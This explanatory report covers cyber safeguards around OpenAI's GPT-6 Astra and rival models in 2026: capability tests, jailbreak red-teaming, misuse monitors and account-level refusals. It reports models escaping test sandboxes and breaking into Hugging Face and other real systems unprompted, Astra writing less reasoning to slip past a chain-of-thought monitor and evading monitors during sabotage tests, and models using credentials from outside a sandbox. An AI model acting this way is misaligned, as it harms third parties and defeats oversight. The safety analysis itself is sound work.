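On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. Over the next few weeks, it delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that safeguards at this level apply during development as well as after release, and that they have to guard against both malicious users getting Astra to attack well-protected systems and Astra attacking such a system without being asked.

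### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, along with standard research tools and up to 64 subagents. They supervised the work but offered no ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra found new flaws in the browser and broke out of its sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the browser build lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its exploit. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

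The security company Irregular also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target. Irregular used different targets from OpenAI, so both results can be right. Still, OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes only two successes of its own. Treating Astra as Critical therefore took some judgement, though the evidence is much stronger than it was for treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

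Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is less informative. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's V8 component, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate on this test was 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September and kept at High.

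### What OpenAI added

The table compares the safeguards OpenAI already used for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model at the High level, with its changes for Astra. GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna kept the GPT-5.6 Sol safeguards.

| Layer | In place at High | Added or changed for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines prohibited cyber requests | Stronger training against jailbreaks; a stricter setting for risky accounts |
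| Live misuse monitor | Topic classifiers, probes and the safety reasoner | Same basic design; more context for risky accounts |
| Monitor for the model's own unauthorised actions | Not part of the public release | Covers most of customers' tool use |
| Access to advanced cyber work | Daybreak Blue and Red | A small group of testers first, with Blue to follow |
| Internal development | Safeguards required only before deployment | Encrypted copies of the model, isolated networks, monitoring of all tool use, alignment tests before staff can use it |

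The live misuse monitor changed least. OpenAI reports that the monitor's safety reasoner performs about as well as GPT-5.5's. Outside experts had bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, so much of the extra protection has to come from the other layers.

One part of the monitor, introduced with GPT-5.6, runs probes on the model's activations as it writes. If the probes suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops showing text to the user while a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. Pausing avoids the partial leaks that were possible with GPT-5.4's blocks, but adds a short delay. OpenAI applies this method only to higher-risk uses and has to retrain the probes for each model.

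OpenAI also uses probes to select conversations for the safety reasoner, sending it any conversation that either a probe or the older topic classifier flags. As a hypothetical example, if each missed 10% of cyber conversations and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 1%. Their mistakes are probably related, so the gain would be smaller, and the reasoner also has to process every conversation that either one flags by mistake.

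### Stricter refusals for risky accounts

OpenAI trained Astra with two boundaries for cyber requests. Most users get the standard one. If OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, it can switch on a stricter one, under which Astra refuses most dual-use work that it would normally do. For example, if a user has repeatedly tried to chain exploits together, Astra might then also refuse a milder request about the same software.

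This makes better use of an account's history than treating every request as new, but it also gives a mistaken assessment wider consequences. OpenAI had planned to move away from account-level checks after the complaints in February, and the stricter boundary brings back some of the same problems for people who do security work without verified access. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool and recommends Daybreak to defenders.

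The company has reason to accept this drawback because it now assesses whole campaigns, which an attacker can split into requests that each look permissible. The worst scenarios it considers are a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and a break-in at major financial institutions that costs billions of dollars.

### How the safeguards did in tests

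OpenAI measured Astra's refusals with a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models, which it had told to get past its GPT models. With monitors switched off, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's style. But the attackers wrote the prompts to work on those earlier models, so the comparison favours Astra. Cyber was Astra's weakest category, and it refused at least 94.7% of the prompts on biology and violence.

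On more ordinary requests the results were mixed. OpenAI scores each response from 0, clearly prohibited, to 1, clearly safe.

| Source of the cyber requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real chats | 0.983 | 0.970 |
| Synthetic agent tasks | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Agent tasks based on real activity | 0.985 | 0.997 |

Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor in chats but better on the more realistic agent tasks, where a model this capable could do the most damage. That looks like a reasonable trade-off, though the differences are small.

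Another test used attackers that adapt over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of the attacker's attempts, so passing is hard when there are many attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra also did better than earlier models on this test.

The company then tested the model and its monitors together. Known cyber jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, produced no successful exploit on ExploitBench. OpenAI also searched for new techniques and found jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development. It says it has added mitigations and is still testing them. OpenAI's automated attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, but customers cannot, so these jailbreaks would be harder for outsiders to find. Part of this search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing that Astra itself needed.

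Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks, and they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI counted a jailbreak only if it unlocked prohibited behaviour and left Astra skilled enough to be useful. None of the companies found one that qualified. This is encouraging, but OpenAI does not say how many hours they spent, although it did for GPT-5.3-Codex, so it is hard to judge how thorough the search was. OpenAI's account of the jailbreak testing also includes no attempt by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5. A comparable attempt on Astra would be the most useful test to add.

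### Attacks that no user requested

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment through a zero-day and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems, as its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes. No user had asked for any of these attacks, so there was no user to refuse, vet or ban. The failures were in containment, which should have kept the models inside the test, and in alignment, which should have kept them from breaking into other people's systems once they could reach them. Developers often turn misuse classifiers off for cyber tests, because blocking a model would hide much of what it can do and would choose to do. OpenAI believes its production safeguards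 would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but the test ran without them. Tests run this way do not show what a customer could get from the public product, and published cyber scores may not either. OpenAI's ExploitBench result for Astra assumes Daybreak Blue access, and the Claude scores in its launch comparison come from Mythos, which runs with fewer classifiers than the public Fable 5.1, as Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* points out.

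OpenAI therefore began with measures inside the company. It paused some training for two weeks, then held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher security requirements. It restarted the largest run on 28 August. It also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and placed an easier target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went after that target in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that having no failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

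For customers, OpenAI added a monitor that reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before and between actions. If the monitor detects a serious problem, such as an agent moving private data without permission, it can pause or end the task. People using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review what happened and continue, but tasks run through the API stop. Like GPT-5.4's blocks, the monitor runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. It does not cover one of OpenAI's older programming interfaces, and on another it cannot always link separate requests that belong to the same task.

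OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over its chain of thought. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target and told it that a monitor would see only its written reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor caught fewer attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack. The monitor OpenAI uses for customers reads both reasoning and actions, so it should do well against blatant attacks. It may do worse against subtle ones, because Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when instructed to sabotage code.

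This monitor can also interrupt honest users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to cybersecurity. If a programmer's agent stops overnight, either the misuse monitor or the monitor for unauthorised actions may have stopped it.

### Astra for defenders

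At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the public version as limited to defensive tasks such as secure code review. In OpenAI's tests, that version completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which a maintainer might want to confirm that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue access, Astra completed 92%. Blue access also raised completion of authorised attack simulations from 7.4% to 76.9%, and it raised completion of vulnerability discovery, analysis and patching to 100%. Astra with Blue access completed only 3.5% of OpenAI's most advanced test requests.

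In September, OpenAI had a version of Astra that suited ordinary defenders and planned to offer it more widely in stages. In November, it still applied the same safeguards to most Blue users of Astra as to everyone else. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and weaker model, had completed 90% of the proof-of-concept requests under Blue, so these users could still get much of this help from it. They lost the most help with difficult flaws, which only Astra might be able to exploit.

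In November, approved Daybreak Red customers also got GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised vulnerability research, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. OpenAI trained it to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised and tested this with a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident. The training should help when an agent strays from its assignment, but much less when a dishonest researcher names someone else's server as an authorised target, because the model would then be staying within its instructions.

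OpenAI also added stricter identity and account security requirements for that risk, along with more monitoring and more frequent check-ins from the model to OpenAI during high-risk work, according to The Vanguard USA. These controls seem necessary, since OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. The model's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 potential issues it found. A well-funded criminal group with access could afford a smaller search of the same kind.

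Some outside evidence of the benefits appeared that autumn. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a November report by two European Union security bodies, ENISA and CERT-EU, on a review of 27 software projects with several frontier models, including OpenAI's. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the potential issues and confirmed 95% of those as genuine. This is better evidence than an AI developer's own count of flaws because the people responsible for the code checked the findings. In Poland, the national response team CERT Polska used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and confirmed that the company's fixes stopped previously observed attacks. Experts directed or verified the work in both cases, so the results provide little evidence of what a less skilled defender would gain from verified access.

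### Fable with fewer blocks

Anthropic kept loosening its safeguards for the public after Fable 5.1. In November it released Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early tests in Anthropic's own apps showed about 60% fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1, 40% fewer biology blocks and 55% fewer blocks overall. If these two subjects accounted for nearly all blocks, cyber must have made up about three quarters of them before the change:

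0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.55

This suggests that cyber safeguards caused most of the interruptions for Fable users, but it does not show how many were mistakes. Blocks could have fallen because the classifiers became more accurate, because Anthropic decided to allow more dual-use work, or both. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is true, most of the removed blocks were probably false positives or requests inside the safety margin, but the claim needs the kind of outside testing that Fable 5 received in June.

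Fable 5.2 still blocks the most dangerous requests, such as penetration testing and exploit development. Blocked cyber requests still go to Claude Opus 4.8, while blocked biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic may keep the older model for cyber because its newer general models are closer to Mythos in skill, and falling back to one of them would do little to hinder someone searching for vulnerabilities. In a test that asked models to rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled found 81.3%.

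Anthropic also lets Claude Enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, its code scanner, without joining the Cyber Verification Program. The scanner limits what customers can ask the model to do, so Anthropic does not have to vet them as closely as it would vet penetration testers. For a company that only wants to repair its own code, the scanner may be more useful than verified access.

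Mythos 5.2 was also less likely than its predecessors to break the rules of a test. Anthropic ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and it could solve most of them only by escaping. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it also expressed suspicion more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

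Google similarly offers a separate, cyber-permissive version of its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, on Google Cloud. All three companies now control how much cyber help customers get partly by limiting which version of a model they may use.

### The position in December

In late November, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its system for detecting misuse across many requests when a customer keeps the records. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), each detection creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can collect it or feed it into the software they already use to track security alerts, then look up the conversations in their own storage. The system also looks for agents that exceed their users' intentions, so one set of records can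 help with both misuse and misalignment. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, and nobody at Anthropic or the provider can read the conversations. If Anthropic considers a bank eligible, the bank can now have zero data retention and still get detection across requests, but it needs people to investigate the alerts.

Anthropic also delayed its next generation of models. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no security incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted more time to protect its model weights and raise its alignment standards, and it reassigned dozens of employees from model development to cybersecurity, monitoring and safeguards. Amodei said the company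 might postpone training again if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.
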